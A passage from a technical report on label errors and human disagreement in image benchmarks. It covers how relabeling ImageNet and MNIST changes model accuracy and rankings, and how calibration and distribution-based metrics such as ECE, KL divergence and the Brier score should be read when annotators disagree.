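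In favor of experts, Volkov and colleagues cite the finding that one expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels on closely related species. The finding comes from Van Horn and colleagues (2015), who built a collection of bird photographs with citizen scientists. It is not evidence that ReImageNet's other species labels are correct, because non-experts assigned those too.

The finding also does not extend to classes that require no special knowledge. Ordinary readers are the authority on whether a mark looks like a 1, but people who share the writer's habits may be better at telling which digit the writer meant. American readers would then have an advantage on MNIST, although Pavlovic and colleagues found no notable regional differences.

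Even when an expert identifies the animals, whether a label is correct depends on what the class means. Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 photographs from four ImageNet classes in the weasel family (weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret). The black-footed ferret is an endangered wild species, but almost all the pictures in its class show domestic ferrets, so the researchers renamed the class "domestic ferret". With the new name, 112 of the 159 original labels (70%) are correct. Their results by class imply that 40 of these 112 are domestic ferrets. Under the old name, those 40 labels would be wrong and the share of correct labels would fall to about 45%, even though the expert would have identified the same animals.

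The other classes have similar problems. In American English, "weasel" can mean the whole family, which includes all four classes. Polecats and domestic ferrets can interbreed, so in some cases there may be no clear biological boundary. Volkov and colleagues generally preferred to rename a class rather than discard its images. They give the example of "tiger cat", whose pictures show striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Whether a "tiger cat" label is an error depends on which definition the researcher adopts.

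### When annotators reconsider

A changed label may itself need revision, as the second round of labeling by Kisel and colleagues shows. It included only images on which the annotators had already overruled ImageNet's label. When GPT-4o disagreed with their new label, they accepted or added its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues say the annotators were right the other half of the time, but the detailed figures imply that the cases don't divide so neatly.

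| Outcome of the second round | Images with one new label (about 990) | Images with several new labels (about 530) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the annotators' label | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Annotators added GPT-4o's answer to their own | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Annotators kept at least part of their label and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Annotators rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

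For images with one new label, annotators completely abandoned that label in 50.6% of the disputes. This happened for about 500 images, more than a quarter of the 1,894 single-label changes in the first round. Counting those changes as corrections after the first round would have been premature.

The second round of labels can also be wrong, because the annotators were no more expert than in the first round. A model's disagreement with a label is a good reason to look at the image again, but it isn't evidence of what the image shows.

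### One correct answer or several

One of two general positions on disagreement is that every image has a single correct answer and disagreement is measurement error. The best support for this position is that more information often ends a dispute. For example, the writer can confirm that a mark was meant as a 7, and the origin of a photograph can identify the snake in it. The position also explains how a unanimous crowd can be wrong. Chew and colleagues say that assuming a single shared truth may be reasonable for object recognition and digit classification.

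The other position is that several answers can be equally defensible. Plank objects to forcing a single truth on questions with several plausible answers, and cites a suggestion that "acceptable" may then be a more useful concept than "right". Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that variation deserves protection for its own sake because it reflects the diversity of human values. They still count a label as an error if it was given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. They report that more than 30% of the examples in two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers contained disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those were pure annotation error.

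Each position has trouble with some images. A single correct answer makes little sense for a woolen cardigan, because ImageNet has classes for both "cardigan" and "wool". The pluralist position has trouble with the snake, because a worker can be careful, understand the instructions and still be wrong in labeling a sidewinder as a horned viper. Xu and colleagues write about subjective language tasks, and their argument from human values has little force when the question is a snake's species.

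A pair of photographs in ReImageNet suggests a way to reconcile the positions. Both show a white, creamy substance on someone's skin. A festival in the background of one suggests body paint, and a beach in the other suggests sunscreen, but Volkov and colleagues note that either interpretation could apply to both. Each scene has a single true answer, but the picture does not settle it, so a viewer can defend either one. Since models receive only the picture, marking one of the answers wrong would penalize them for lacking information they had no way to get.

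### A model with room for both positions

Chew and colleagues express both positions in one framework. They start with a shared truth $\mu_j$ for item $j$ and allow the truth as annotator $i$ sees it to differ:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}.$$

The term $\delta_{ij}$ is a lasting difference in how this person interprets this item. The answer given on occasion $t$ then depends on the personal truth and on the three sources of error introduced earlier, which are the item's difficulty $\beta_j$, the annotator's general tendency $\rho_i$ and momentary influences $\sigma_{ijt}$:

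$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

If every $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, there is one truth and all disagreement is error. Otherwise, two people can give different answers and each be right by their own interpretation.

One answer per person cannot separate a lasting interpretation from a slip. Chew and colleagues therefore use data in which annotators later reviewed their own and each other's labels. They model the probability that judge $k$ accepts the label that annotator $i$ gave to item $j$:

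$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + a_i + b_k + c_j + d_{ik}.$$

$\alpha$ is a baseline, $a_i$ is how acceptable the annotator's labels are in general, $b_k$ is how lenient the judge is, $c_j$ is how easy the item is, and $d_{ik}$ is how well this judge and this annotator agree beyond what the other terms predict. A single truth with some hard items describes the data better if items differ far more than people and pairs do, while personal truths describe it better if annotators and pairs differ far more than items do.

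Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe the task better.

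The evidence for this seems weak. By the paper's own criterion, the variances for annotators and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. Only the judges differ a lot, which could mean that some are stricter than others. The pairs also include people reviewing their own answers, so a tendency to approve them would raise the variance between pairs.

Chew and colleagues warn that stable patterns of agreement do not prove that several answers are correct. Specialists and novices may each agree among themselves because only the specialists know the answer. With the two snakes, such a pattern would look like two interpretations even though one group was wrong. The digit study collected no reviews of this kind, so its data cannot show whether readers would stand by their answers.

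### Sorting the changed labels

The following procedure combines ReImageNet's categories with the digit study's "unsure" answers and the reviews that Chew and colleagues used. It treats each mode shift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a correction.

1. Choose the standard before looking at the new votes. It may be the writer's intent, readers' perception or a fact about the object. Write down the definition of each class as well, including any change of name.

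2. Check that the shift is stable. Since repeated majority votes often differ, ask a new panel, or ask experts if the answer requires special knowledge. If they do not confirm the change, keep the original label and mark the image as unresolved.

3. Look for a valid class. A verdict of "no valid class" requires several reviewers to search the full class list independently and find nothing that fits. ReImageNet's annotators could choose "None of ImageNet classes", but had instructions to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt. For digits, the standard matters again. A mark that readers reject as a digit can still be a valid 7 if the form and the writer's other digits show that the writer meant one.

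4. Test the original label separately from the new one. A verdict of "several valid classes" requires evidence that each class applies, such as a box around each object. For a single object, the class definitions can provide the evidence. Every agaric is a mushroom, and a wall clock can also be an analog clock. If the original label is among the valid classes, it is incomplete but not wrong. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a cellular telephone. If several classes apply but the original is not among them, the image has several valid classes and a label error.

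5. Look for proof of an error. The evidence has to show that the original label fails the chosen standard. For intent, this could be the NIST form together with other digits by the same writer. For a species, it could be a distinguishing feature or a reliable record of where the photograph came from. For perception, a large new panel that almost unanimously sees another class is enough. Some cases are easy, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier".

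6. Look for positive evidence of ambiguity. A lack of proof for either answer is not enough. Better evidence is that individual annotators accept both classes or are unsure between them, and that people on each side stand by their answer when they see the image again. For a factual question, experts should also be unable to decide from the image. In the sentence study, annotators had about a third lower odds of rejecting their own labels on ambiguous items than on others, which suggests that they had reasons for those answers. Pavlovic and colleagues noticed in a few examples that repeated training runs differed most in their confidence on digits with two valid readings, and less on digits with obvious annotator noise. This could help to find candidates, but a few examples cannot justify a verdict.

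If none of the four verdicts has enough evidence, the image stays unresolved. The same image can receive different verdicts under different standards. The label on the 7 that looks like a 1 is correct if the standard is what the writer intended. If the standard is what readers perceive, the label is wrong when nearly all of them see a 1 and ambiguous when they are split. Benchmark creators should therefore publish the standard and the evidence with each verdict, and keep the answers that lost the vote. Xu and colleagues point to courts as a model, since judges who disagree still issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

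## Recomputing reported accuracy with new labels

Once a test set has new labels, researchers can rescore any model whose predictions they have kept. The predictions stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the labels or from the rule for counting an answer as correct.

### The accuracy-change formula

Let $\hat y_i$ be the model's top answer for image $i$, $y_i$ the original label and $y_i'$ the new majority label. With $N$ test images, top-1 accuracy changes by

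$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big([\hat y_i = y_i'] - [\hat y_i = y_i]\big),$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If an image keeps its label, its two brackets cancel. If it has a mode shift, it adds 1 when the model gives the new label, subtracts 1 when the model gives the old one, and adds nothing when the model gives a third class. Writing $G$ for the number of shifted images on which the model gives the new label and $L$ for the number on which it gives the old one,

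$$\Delta A = \frac{G - L}{N}.$$

Relabeling cannot raise or lower a model's accuracy by more than the share of images whose labels change, and the effect is usually smaller. If 3% of the labels change and a model gives the new label on half of those images, the old label on a third and something else on the rest, its accuracy rises by half a percentage point.

New labels can change the accuracy gap between two models by up to twice the share of images whose labels changed, because one model may gain on every such image while the other loses. Images on which both models give the same answer don't affect the gap.

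### Two models near the ceiling on MNIST

Northcutt and colleagues found 15 label errors among MNIST's 10,000 test digits. A majority of workers chose a different digit from the label for ten of them, and neither of the two digits offered for three. A model that agreed with all 13 of these majorities would miss at least 13 of the original labels, so it could score at most 99.87%. Any model that scores higher has matched some labels that most workers rejected. It may have recognized what the writer intended or been lucky, but the extra accuracy does not reflect closer agreement with human readers.

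The following two models are hypothetical. The ten shifted digits are the ones for which a majority chose another digit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against the old labels | 20 | 25 |
| Accuracy on the old labels | 99.80% | 99.75% |
| Shifted digits on which it gives the old label | 8 | 3 |
| Shifted digits on which it gives the new label | 2 | 7 |
| Change in correct answers | −6 | +4 |
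| Accuracy on the new labels | 99.74% | 99.79% |

Model A leads by five digits on the old labels and trails by five on the new ones. In principle, changing ten labels can shift the gap by 20 digits, or 0.2 percentage points. A significance test does not account for such changes because it assumes the labels are correct. Yadav and Bottou calculate that a lead of only four digits can be significant.

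The other five wrong labels have no agreed replacement. Northcutt and colleagues remove images like these before computing what they call corrected accuracy. If Model A had matched all five old labels and Model B had matched none, removing the five images would widen B's lead from five images to ten.

### The digit study

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on several kinds of labels and scored each against the old and new majority labels. On contested MNIST digits, accuracy was 1.4 to 4.7 points higher against the new labels, depending on the network and its training labels. The paper summarizes this as 3% and describes it as a result for the MNIST subset. But scores on unanimous digits did not change, so the rise over the whole test portion was only about 0.5 to 1.6 points.

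The test portion has 457 digits, and the reported percentages imply that 189 of them are contested. Accuracy on these rose by 3.2 points on average across all networks and training labels, a net gain of six correct digits. If test labels changed at the same rate as in the whole sample, about 14 to 18 of the contested digits had a mode shift, so accuracy could have risen by at most 7 to 10 points. The networks must have predicted the old label or a third digit for many of the shifted images.

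Even networks trained on the original labels scored higher on the new ones, by 1.4 to 3.2 points on contested digits. The new labels probably describe how the shapes look better than the original ones do, but part of the rise comes from how the digits were selected. Pavlovic and colleagues used a small network to select the hard digits, and similar networks' predictions will tend to differ from the same original labels. A random sample of shifted MNIST digits might produce a smaller rise per changed label.

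On Ambiguous-MNIST, the change is much larger and reverses the order of the training labels. These are the results for LeNet on all 373 test images:

| LeNet trained on | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label distributions | 87.67% | 60.46% | −27.2 |
| Human majority labels | 61.39% | 65.28% | +3.9 |
| Human soft labels, "unsure" counted as half | 63.72% | 71.63% | +7.9 |
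| Human soft labels, "unsure" counted in full | 63.63% | 72.12% | +8.5 |

The network trained on the classifier's labels drops from first place to last. Relabeling changed about 33% of the labels in the whole sample. If a similar share changed in the test set, the formula implies that this network gave the old label on 27% to 30% of all test images and the new label on no more than 3%. It had learned to copy the classifier, even on images where people see a different digit.

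Each network did best on the kind of label it had learned from. This reversal does not show that the human labels are right, since these digits have no intended answer. Readers would have concluded that training on human labels lowers accuracy by about 24 points if they had seen only the first column, and that it raises accuracy by 5 to 12 points if they had seen only the second.

The maximum achievable score is also lower with the new labels. When people are closely divided on a digit, the majority label depends partly on which six or so people happened to answer, which no network can predict. The best score on contested synthetic digits was only 65.5%.

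### ImageNet and the rule that any valid class counts

Volkov and colleagues changed both the labels and the scoring rule when they rescored ten models with ReImageNet. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any class that annotators found in the image, or a near-synonym of one. The researchers dropped the 1,886 images with no valid class, leaving 48,114.

| Model | Kind | Old labels (rank) | New labels (rank) | Change in points |
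|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% (1) | 91.38% (1) | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82% (2) | 90.52% (2) | +0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07% (3) | 88.23% (5) | +1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | image–text | 86.74% (4) | 88.99% (3) | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | supervised | 86.49% (5) | 87.69% (7) | +1.20 |
| SigLIP2 | image–text | 85.82% (6) | 88.43% (4) | +2.61 |
| SigLIP | image–text | 84.87% (7) | 87.86% (6) | +2.99 |
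| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% (8) | 77.64% (8) | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% (9) | 77.04% (9) | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% (10) | 74.87% (10) | +5.39 |

When accuracy is recomputed with the new labels, multimodal language models gain 5 to 6 points, while supervised models trained on ImageNet's own labels gain at most 1.2 points. The supervised models are still at least ten points more accurate than the language models.

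Some of these gains would occur even if every original label were right. Suppose a photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a desk and a keyboard. A model that answers "desk" was wrong under the old rule and is right under the new one. In 15,279 of the images, the original label is one of several valid classes, so the new rule can only raise a model's score on them. For this reason, Volkov and colleagues warn that the new scores are not directly comparable with the single-label scores of the past decade.

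Relabeling can change whether many of a model's answers count as correct while barely changing its overall accuracy. In their earlier relabeling of 625 ImageNet classes, Kisel and colleagues also report how often each model was right under both sets of labels. Subtracting this share from the model's accuracy under the old labels gives the share of images on which a correct answer became wrong, and subtracting it from the accuracy under the new labels gives the share on which a wrong answer became correct.

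| Model | Old labels | New labels | Correct only on old labels | Correct only on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 5.76% | 5.67% |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.30% | 86.83% | 4.37% | 7.90% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 3.61% | 9.57% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.11% | 47.94% | 1.33% | 12.16% |

The new labels barely changed EVA-02's accuracy, but they changed whether its answer counted as correct for more than 11% of the images. An answer that matched the original label can become wrong only where the annotators rejected that label and found another class, which happened on 2,972 of the 31,250 images. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 1,800 of these, or 61%. SigLIP 2 did so on 46% and GPT-4o on 38%.

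The most likely reason is that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labeling habits. If most training photographs labeled with a wild species show its domestic relative, a supervised model learns to apply that label to the domestic animal, which counts as correct under the old test labels. Kisel and colleagues similarly conclude that models that depend less on ImageNet's training labels benefit more from relabeling. But EVA-02 may have been right, and the annotators wrong, on some of the 1,800 images.

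Kisel and colleagues also raised scores by counting every answer as correct on the 1,345 images with no valid class, which can increase a model's accuracy by as much as 4.3 points. If PaliGemma 2 had matched the old labels on those images as often as on the others, this rule would account for about 2.7 points of its 10.8-point gain. Dropping such images, as Volkov and colleagues later did, seems better, because a model should not get credit for an image with no right answer.

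### Where DINOv3 and SigLIP2 change places

DINOv3 scores higher than SigLIP2 on the old labels (86.49% vs. 85.82%) but lower on the new ones (87.69% vs. 88.43%). Whether someone should now prefer SigLIP2 depends on where its new lead comes from, which the breakdown by image type shows fairly clearly.

| Images | Number | DINOv3 | SigLIP2 | SigLIP2's lead in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid class, old label right | 28,685 | 94.08% | 93.55% | −152 |
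| One valid class, old label wrong | 2,763 | 35.87% | 42.96% | +196 |
| Several valid classes, old label among them | 15,279 | 90.29% | 91.75% | +223 |
| Several valid classes, old label not among them | 1,387 | 30.06% | 36.63% | +91 |

On images with only one valid class, where the looser rule makes almost no difference, the models nearly tie, with SigLIP2 ahead by 44 images out of 31,448. If the models differed in correctness on 2,000 of these images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 45. Nearly all of SigLIP2's lead comes from images with several valid classes. The new labels therefore give good reason to doubt that DINOv3 is the better classifier, but weaker evidence that SigLIP2 is.

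Volkov and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They cropped 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one annotated object, expanding each region as far as possible without touching another object's box, so that a model could not score by naming something else in the scene. On these crops, SigLIP2 reaches 77.95% accuracy and DINOv3 reaches 74.41%. SigLIP2-g replaces EVA-02 in first place, with 78.87% against 77.81%. These results support the new order, but cropping also favors some models. The supervised models learned from whole photographs, and their accuracy drops more than that of the others when the surroundings are removed.

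OpenCLIP's suggestions to the annotators may also have favored the SigLIP models, which match images with text in a similar way. The annotators may have included some valid classes in the new labels because OpenCLIP suggested them.

### Northcutt's reversed rankings

Northcutt and colleagues made the best-known claim that wrong labels change rankings. In 2021 they rescored 34 ImageNet models and found that removing or correcting the label errors left the ranking on the whole test set largely unchanged. The ranking did change on the images for which a majority of workers had agreed on a class other than the original label. On these images, NASNet-large, a high-capacity model, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

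Arithmetic partly explains this kind of reversal. On an image whose label changed, a model that gives the old label cannot also give the new one. If every model always gave one or the other, each model's two accuracies would add up to 100%, and one ranking would be the exact reverse of the other. The way the images were selected probably also helped some models. Northcutt and colleagues had used a ResNet-50 to find ImageNet's suspicious labels, so a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels on these images before people accepted them. It is unsurprising that ResNet-50 rose to second place and the smaller ResNet to first.

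Northcutt and colleagues also asked how common such images would have to be before the overall ranking changed. They removed correctly labeled images at random, which makes the corrected ones a larger share of the test set. If $A_C$ is a model's accuracy on the corrected images $C$, $A_B$ its accuracy on the other images $B$, and $x$ the fraction of $B$ removed, its expected accuracy is

$$A(x) = \frac{|C|\,A_C + (1-x)\,|B|\,A_B}{|C| + (1-x)\,|B|}.$$

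ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when images with corrected labels make up 9% of the test set, about three times their actual share of 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 network overtakes VGG-19 when the share rises by about five points from 0.2%. The CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 images, so a single image changes accuracy on the corrected set by more than five points.

They suggest that large models fit systematic label errors more closely than small ones, so a small model may be the better choice where labels are poor. EVA-02 often repeats rejected labels, which is consistent with the first claim. The second claim has less support, because EVA-02 stayed in first place in both later relabelings, which covered all images of the chosen classes, not just those a ResNet-50 had flagged.

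### Multi-label images and ImageNetV2

In 2019, researchers followed ImageNet's original procedure to collect a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. The researchers thought the new images were slightly harder, but many people took the drop as a sign that models had become too closely fitted to the old test set.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from scoring multi-label images against a single label. Across the 315 models they tested, accuracy with one correct label per image was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet validation set. When any valid class counted as correct, the difference shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was below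 one point. Multi-label images made up about 48% of ImageNetV2 but only 16% of the original set, so single-label scoring would penalize models more often on ImageNetV2.

These two shares come from different relabelings, which weakens the comparison. Anzaku and colleagues used the ReaL labels for the original set and their own group's labels for ImageNetV2. By their counts, an image has on average about 1.2 accepted classes in the original set and 1.9 in ImageNetV2. If the ImageNetV2 annotators were more thorough, models had more ways to be right on that set, and the gap would shrink even if the photographs were equally complex.

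Other evidence supports this. An earlier study by Shankar and colleagues labeled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid classes in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. ReImageNet's figure for the original set, 33.3%, is also about twice the ReaL figure. If the true difference is about 4 points, and models do equally well on each type of image in both sets, that difference can explain at most about 4 points of the drop. It would probably explain much less, because models often name the labeled object even when the image contains others.

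Anzaku and colleagues note that their shares differ from the earlier ones and attribute this to sampling and annotation methods. They conclude that models do about as well on ImageNetV2 on average, or better. Their results don't fully support this, because some models lose up to 11 points under the more generous rule.

The paper also reports a gap of only 0 to 6 points on a stricter measure, which compares a model's top $k$ answers with all $k$ valid classes of an image. As defined, this measure averages over all 1,000 classes, and nearly all of them count as matches because they are absent from both lists. A model that misclassified an image with one valid class would still score 99.8%. But the paper reports scores of around 70% on a related set of artificial images, so the actual calculation must have been different, and it is hard to know what the smaller gap means.

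Multi-label scoring probably explains some of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it. Anzaku and colleagues cite work that instead attributed most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the dataset's creators matched the new images to the old, leaving 3.6 points unexplained. A fair test would have the same annotators label random images from both sets without knowing which set each came from.

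### Benchmarks built from model failures

When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from images that existing models get wrong. A correct answer also counts as wrong when the label is mistaken, so this selection collects label errors along with difficult images. Guo measured the effect by applying such selections to ImageNet's validation set and checking the selected images against ReImageNet.

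If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the full set, $f$ the share of all images that survive and $c$ the share of wrongly labeled images that survive, the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Of all images with a certain annotation, 11.1% have a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,833 images (3.7%) that all 66 supervised classifiers missed. This implies that the classifiers all missed about 21% of the wrongly labeled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. Judged against the ReaL labels, 69% of the 1,833 images are wrongly labeled.

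Another 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show several objects. Only 11% are what the builder of a hard benchmark wants, namely correctly labeled photographs of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers can name. For 71% of the survivors, at least one classifier named something that was in the picture.

Each time stricter selection halves the number of selected images, the share with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.34 if the builder adds more models and 1.49 if each model has to fail on more views of the image. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern, and it predicted the results for two other families of classifiers with an average error of 2.4 points. The curve was less accurate on new images from ImageNetV2, where it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers miss would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 67%.

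The curve also fails when models may choose from only some of the classes. ImageNet-A allowed 200 of the 1,000. When Guo repeated a version of its selection, 24% of the surviving images had a wrong label, while the curve predicted 60%. The restriction makes many confusions impossible, about equally often for correctly and incorrectly labeled images, so fewer images survive but the share with wrong labels does not rise. The 61% is therefore not a general estimate for hard benchmarks.

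Guo then rescored 103 models on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. The result depends heavily on the rule:

- If the new classes count in addition to the original label, the best model's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. This rule can only raise scores, because it still gives credit for wrong original labels.
- If only classes that annotators found in the image count, the same model goes from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that have a valid class. The change could be zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points.

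Under the second rule, the model gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right. Many more answers had been marked right than wrong, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

Rankings changed less than the more generous accuracy figures suggest. Guo compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Under the stricter rule, tau was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The 103 models form 5,253 pairs, so a tau of 0.93 means roughly 180 pairs changed order. Label errors affect most models in the same direction, so they cancel out in many comparisons. Someone choosing between two closely matched models may still be comparing one of the pairs that changed order.

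Model rankings are less stable on the hardest images. Guo took images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept the 444 for which both relabelings confirmed that the labeled class was the only one present. On these, 36 models not used to select the images averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 22% before the check. Tau between their rankings before and after was 0.85, and one model moved by eight places. When the set was restricted to images that all 66 classifiers had missed, tau fell to 0.72. But only 41 confirmed images remained, so each image counted for 2.4 percentage points and much of the reordering may be chance.

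New labels can also change a conclusion about a whole class of models. Guo compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from its ordinary ImageNet score. Image–text models averaged 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. On the half of the images that people had relabeled, the shortfall only shrank, from 12.5 points to 8.4. The overall reversal depends on the images from other sources, whose labels two AI models corrected.

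## Scoring a model against the whole label distribution

Accuracy depends only on a model's top answer, even when several answers count as correct. Suppose 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. One model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, while another gives them 0.65 and 0.35. Both count as correct because "cat" is the majority label, but the second model's probabilities are much closer to people's answers.

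### Measuring the distance from human answers

Write $p_c$ for the share of people who choose class $c$ and $q_c$ for the model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the human answers is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

For the 0.99 model, the divergence is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.01)$, or about 1.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the 0.65 model, it is about 0.005 nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Pavlovic and colleagues use the divergence as their main measure and the Brier score as a check.

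Cross-entropy is the expected loss from the start of this report, with the human shares as weights:

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The cross-entropy between the distribution of human answers, $p$, and the model's predicted distribution, $q$, equals their KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| q)$, plus the entropy of the human answers, $H(p)$. Because $H(p)$ is the same for every model, cross-entropy and KL divergence rank models identically, but the lowest possible cross-entropy is $H(p)$, not zero. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions, $\sum_c (q_c - p_c)^2$, and total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

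| Measure | Model with 0.99 and 0.01 | Model with 0.65 and 0.35 | Exact human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against the majority label | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss against the one-hot label "cat" | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy with the human answers | 1.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.18 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.304 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0 |

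The measures differ in how heavily they penalize a model for giving almost no probability to a label that people choose. If the confident model raised "cat" from 0.99 to 0.9999, its divergence would grow from 1.18 to 3.01, but its Brier score only from 0.304 to 0.320. Divergence suits uses in which giving a plausible class almost no probability is a serious error. The Brier score cannot exceed 2 for any image, so a few extreme predictions affect the average Brier score less than the average divergence.

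Peterson and colleagues introduced second-best accuracy as an easier-to-read measure, but gave no formula. The natural definition is the share of images on which the model's second most probable class is also people's second most common answer. If a photograph of a cat looks somewhat like a dog, a model gets credit for ranking dog second instead of truck, however little probability it gives dog. Both models above therefore get full credit. The measure also has no clear meaning for the 36% of CIFAR-10H photographs on which everyone agreed. Where 50 people agree and one does not, that one person's answer determines the second-best class.

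### Why expected calibration error misleads

A model is calibrated in the usual sense if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting predictions into bins according to the probability of the top class. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ of the $N$ images, it compares average confidence with accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big| .$$

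If people split 60 to 40 between cat and dog on each of 100 photographs, a model that reports exactly these shares matches every majority label, but its confidence is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.40. A model that assigns 0.99 to cat has an ECE of 0.01. To reach zero, a model must assign a probability of 1 to cat, even though 40% of people labelled each photograph a dog.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, made this argument and tested it on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. They compared RoBERTa, a language model, with an "oracle" that outputs the share of people who chose each label. The oracle had an accuracy of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these pairs, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary benchmark.

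They also applied temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes every prediction less confident but never changes the top answer. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual predictions matched those answers almost exactly.

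The two goals can conflict. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to human distributions. For the language model DistilBERT on one part of ChaosNLI, the temperature fitted to human distributions improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened ECE from 0.091 to 0.130. In the other five language tests, both measures improved.

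Baan and colleagues trace the problem to the majority label, which they consider a bad standard of correctness when people disagree, and they replace ECE with other measures. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE and changes only the reference labels. It draws each image's label at random from its annotators' answers and averages the result over 100 draws. If annotators split 60–40 on a photograph, a model with 0.6 confidence in the majority label is then right 60% of the time, which matches its confidence. On CIFAR-10H, methods that calibrated models on majority labels left an error of 4% to 5% by this measure, while methods that allowed for ambiguity brought it below 2%.

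*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated yes-or-no task. As the number of examples grows, a perfect model's ECE tends to zero if labels are drawn at random from the true probabilities, but settles at 0.115 if each label is set to the more probable answer. Leznik also argues, mistakenly, that random labels favor an overconfident model because a prediction of 0.51 is about 0.5 away from every individual label. ECE averages the labels in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, so when the true probability is 0.51, a model that predicts 0.51 scores close to 0 and one that predicts 0.99 scores about 0.48.

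Even with random labels, ECE measures only the top class, and only on average. A model that assigns 0.7 to its top class on each of two photographs has no error if 90% of people choose that class on one and 50% on the other. It also gets the same score whether it assigns the remaining 0.3 to "dog" or to "truck". This is the main reason to prefer measures that compare distributions image by image. Baan and colleagues propose total variation distance, the difference between the model's entropy and people's, and the share of items on which the model ranks all the classes as people do. The last two are incomplete on their own. A model that assigns 40% to cat and 60% to dog has the same entropy as people who split 60% cat and 40% dog. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that the ranking measure does not use the actual probabilities.

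### The highest possible agreement with one person

A researcher who scores a model against one randomly chosen annotator per image cannot expect 100% agreement. If the model names class $c$ for image $i$, the annotator agrees with probability $p_{ic}$, which is highest when $c$ is the most common answer. Choosing answers at random doesn't help, because the expected agreement is then an average of the shares and cannot exceed the largest. Over $N$ images, the ceiling is

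$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_c p_{ic}.$$

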